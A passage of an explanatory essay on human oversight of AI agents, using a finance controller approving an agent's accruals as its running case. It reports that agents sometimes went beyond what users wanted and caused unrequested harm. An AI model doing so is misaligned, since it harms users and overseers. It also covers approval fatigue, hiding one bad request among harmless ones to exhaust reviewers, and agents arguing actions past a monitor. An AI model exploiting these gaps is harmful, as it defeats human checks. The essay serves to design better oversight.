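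Holding works badly when the agent needs the real result before it can continue. If the controller rejects the rate, the server also has to tell the agent, and every draft that used the rate needs recalculating. People still have to spend time reviewing held changes. A company that held all 30 exchange rates separately could get the careless approvals that AWS warns about, and less scrutiny of the one rate that mattered. It would do better to show the controller a single list of the month's overrides, with the $300,000 effect of the euro rate at the top.

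## Does the person who approves catch errors?

Moving the euro rate to the top of the controller's list helps only if the controller then questions it. Only experiments can show how many errors approvers catch, and the most direct experiment to date tested people supervising a coding agent.

### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing Claude Code's permission prompts on several plans with an automated check that reads each command and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the experiment behind the change.

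A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also gives the number that only one of the two caught, which is enough to fill in the rest:

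| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

People refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they're approving.

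Anthropic's usage data is consistent with this but is weaker evidence. Users reject only 3 percent of permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Approving a plan means deciding about the work as a whole, and people evidently do stop to think about it. But they may reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

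About 62 percent of users have switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A finance team that had to approve hundreds of entries a day would probably look for similar shortcuts.

The experiment is limited evidence about accounting, because a controller could do better or worse than the testers. A controller might do better because they answer for the accounts, whereas the testers worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs and faced no consequences for missing a command. A controller might do worse because accounting errors can be harder to see. The planted command was visibly dangerous, but an accrual of $48,000 looks normal until someone opens the lawyers' estimate and finds $84,000.

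Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells an agent that gets more done when nobody interrupts it, and it promotes the productivity gains in the same announcement. Anthropic doesn't report there how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The engineering post does report false alarms for an earlier version, which blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff. That version missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted.

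Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than Anthropic's other comparison because users mostly chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and publishing a company's accounts seems closer to such a change than to a routine command.

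At a detection rate of 13.6 percent, a controller who has to approve all 8,000 entries over 20 working days would catch about five of the agent's 40 wrong entries. The other 35 would post with the controller's approval. The $8,000 of approval time would cost about $1,470 for each error caught, compared with $200 if the controller caught them all. This is only an illustration because the rate comes from a different job, but a controller who spends a minute on each entry would pass the fiftieth within the first hour.

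### Accountants, teachers and radiologists

There is little direct evidence on accountants. Choi and Xie (2025) registered a plan to have about 300 accountants classify transactions and reconcile accounts, some with AI assistance, and to measure their errors. Their paper, *Human + AI in Accounting*, describes the experiment as a pilot and its analysis as preliminary. Most of its findings come from a survey of 277 accountants and the records of 79 small and mid-sized firms.

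Those findings are fairly encouraging about the work overall, since firms that used AI closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner and kept more detailed ledgers. But experience affected how accountants reviewed the AI's output. Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* that senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the software had flagged it as uncertain. Choi and Xie told CFO Dive that less experienced accountants may also underuse good suggestions.

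A company could respond by letting only senior staff approve changes. That would help with entries where the software has low confidence, but an agent may misread $84,000 as $48,000 with high confidence. Of the accountants surveyed, 62 percent were concerned about AI errors, but the survey doesn't show that they caught more of them than the others did.

Financial managers may also trust AI more than they trust people. In an experiment described by the Wisconsin School of Business, managers decided how far to accept an auditor's valuation of a patent. Managers whose companies used AI accepted an amount nearly 20 percent closer to the auditor's figure when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person. Deferring to the AI isn't a mistake if its valuation is good, so researchers need a task with a known answer to find out whether people defer to AI when it is wrong.

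Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used such a task with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10, with a checklist showing which of the five answers were right. Some saw work with four right answers, which deserved 8, and others saw work with one right answer, which deserved 2. The researchers randomly varied whether teachers believed a colleague or an AI system had given the mark, then asked them to give their own.

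When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of about 1.4 points from the right answer if they thought a colleague had set it, and about 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the error was 22 percent larger under the AI label. When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. Rigissa Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that when AI is strict, "people read that as competence."

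Younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to harsh AI marks, though Goulas and colleagues advise caution about differences between groups. For an approver, the size of the remaining error matters more than the effect of the label. The original mark was wrong by three points and the checklist revealed the answer, yet even the teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague removed only a little over half of a harsh error. Fatigue can't explain this, since they had only one exercise to review. No real student's grade depended on their answer, so they also had little at stake.

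People can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. People seem to be bad at deciding when to trust AI, and an approver has to make that decision for every entry.

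### Three people and a $900 million payment

Adding approvers doesn't necessarily prevent errors, as a Citibank mistake that involved no AI shows. The bank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon on behalf of the lenders. On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent nearly $900 million, enough to repay the whole loan years early.

Three people had to agree before Citibank sent the money. One entered the payment, another checked it, and a senior manager approved it. According to a February 2021 ruling by the trial judge, Jesse Furman, Citibank's loan software could handle this interest payment only if the staff entered it as though the borrower were repaying the loan, then directed the principal to an internal account. To do that, they had to enter an account number in each of three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal".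 They filled in only "principal", and all three people believed that was enough.

The manager approved the request, replying that it looked good and that the principal was going to the internal account. When the checker went to release the payment, the software showed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but not how much. The checker expected this warning because the interest was supposed to leave the bank, and clicked "yes" to continue.

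Separation of duties didn't help because all three people had the same false belief about the software, so each repeated the error. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have agreed with them. If they had seen a line reading "$900 million will leave the bank", any of the three would have had a good chance of stopping the payment.

Citibank spent more than two years trying to recover about $500 million that ten lenders had kept. Furman ruled that they could keep it, but an appeals court overturned his ruling in September 2022, according to Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022). The appeals court noted that the debt wasn't yet due and that the payment was odd enough to have alerted the lenders. Citibank settled with all ten that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

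### A clearer screen and more confidence

The Revlon case suggests that a better screen would help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to build one for Magentic-UI, a research program from Microsoft in which an agent uses a web browser. They ran three studies of 12 people each.

In the first study, people used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of those three worked out the right answer.

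The second study compared different summaries of the agent's work. People recognized 39 percent of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two designs, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A controller could make the same mistake if an agent opened the right file and found the right supplier but copied the wrong number.

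In the third study, a new display combined the list of requirements and assumptions with highlighted evidence and links to the original web pages. Each person judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one.

| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when a person caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
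| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster, but they made only two more correct judgments out of 48. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. The study had only 12 people, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But people also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, which suggests that a tidier approval screen may not be enough.

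One possible cause is the green check marks that the new interface placed beside requirements. These were based on the agent's own account, so a check mark appeared even if the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement. An approval screen would have the same fault if it showed "agrees with lawyers' estimate" only because the agent reported it. The accounting server should make that comparison itself or leave the box empty.

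### How much attention there is to spend

Many people assume that sending more changes to a reviewer can only make a system safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how it could do the reverse, for much the same reason as IDC's warning that reviewers tire. The chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action falls with the number of reviews already done, ℓ, once that number passes the reviewer's capacity, *C*:

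*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews catches every error up to the 25th review, 60 percent of errors at the 45th, and 20 percent from the 65th onward.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, which an automated guard had scored for risk. If the guard sent every action to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. If it sent only the riskiest 64 percent, 42 percent got through, even though the guard let some dangerous actions pass. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by surrounding one bad request with harmless ones. When the guard referred most routine actions, 50 harmless requests gave the attack a 40 percent chance of success.

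These are simulations, and the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study with real people. Anthropic's testers did get worse with practice, which supports the general pattern of decline. But they missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on, so it is generous to assume that a reviewer starts out perfect.

The model does help show what a company gains by asking for fewer approvals. If the controller reviews 400 entries in a day, the formula gives an average catch rate of about 29 percent, compared with 87 percent for 50 entries. Sending only 50 therefore catches more errors in total if those 50 include at least a third of the wrong entries. Fifty entries chosen at random would include only an eighth of the wrong ones, so the company needs a reasonably good way to choose.

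### Making approvals worth more

People who favor human-only approval can accept this evidence and reply that companies should change what they ask approvers to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects many ways to do this, including giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks, and removing productivity targets that reward quick approval. It is a position paper that draws these proposals from earlier research on automation, and it does not test how well they work together. Four of the proposals fit accounting particularly well.

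The controller might catch more errors with fewer, larger approvals, such as reviewing the month's accruals as one list after rule-based approval has dealt with the routine entries. The evidence is indirect. People push back on plans far more than on individual commands, and Turan's model favors a shorter queue, but neither result comes from comparing people given a few large approvals with people given many small ones. Larger approvals can also hide errors. If 40 accruals total $900,000, a $36,000 error changes the total by 4 percent, which could easily look like normal variation. The list needs to show each accrual next to last month's figure, with the largest changes first.

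Putting source documents such as the lawyers' letter beside the draft entry lets the controller see $84,000 and $48,000 at the same time. The nearest test of this is the radiology experiment, where Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists performed better when they had information about the case that the AI lacked. A controller who knows that a trial began in March has the same kind of advantage. But people using the new Magentic-UI display also had linked evidence, and they accepted just as many wrong answers.

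A stronger version would have the controller enter a figure before seeing the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment, and it is meant to stop people from anchoring on the AI's answer. Even if the controller was tired, as long as they correctly copied 84,000 from the letter, the server would report that the draft had 48,000. Doing this for 400 entries a day would be impractical, but it takes a few seconds for each of the ten largest accruals. Some users may resent the extra step. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

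The company can add a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue and count how many the controller catches. The server has to mark these drafts secretly and refuse to post them even if the controller approves them, just as the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment never ran. That experiment shows that planted errors can measure attention, but it didn't test whether they also improve it.

Small numbers of planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share a controller catches. If a controller catches 10 out of 20 in a month, the true rate could plausibly be from 30 to 70 percent. If the controller still catches half after a year and 240 planted errors, the range narrows to about 44 to 56 percent. The planted errors should also resemble the agent's real ones, because a controller who spots every absurd amount may still miss a cost in the wrong account.

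Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without reviewing any better. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. For accruals, the company can also compare approved amounts with the bills that arrive later, to check how well the controller catches real errors without planting any.

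Before a person reviews the drafts, software could compare each one with its source document and hold those that don't match. Anthropic's experiment gives this remedy the strongest support, though it measured the check and the testers separately, not in sequence. The check needs to be selective. According to *AuditCopilot* (2025), the standard rule-based tests that auditors run on journal entries flag a huge number of transactions. A controller who had to clear them all would be back to approving a long queue. At the 0.4 percent false-alarm rate in Anthropic's earlier test, 400 entries a day would produce fewer than two false alarms.

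Anthropic's check also ignores the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't use them to get an action allowed. An accounting check could likewise read the lawyers' letter and the draft entry but not the agent's reasons. If it used the same model as the agent, it might still misread the letter in the same way.

The experiment gives less support for relying on a person to catch what the check misses. The check let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of them, or about 5 percent. If their misses had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch as well. The testers also didn't know that an automated check had seen the commands, and an approver who does know may look less closely. A company that installs such a check could plant some of its test errors after it, to find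 out whether the controller still catches anything the check has passed.
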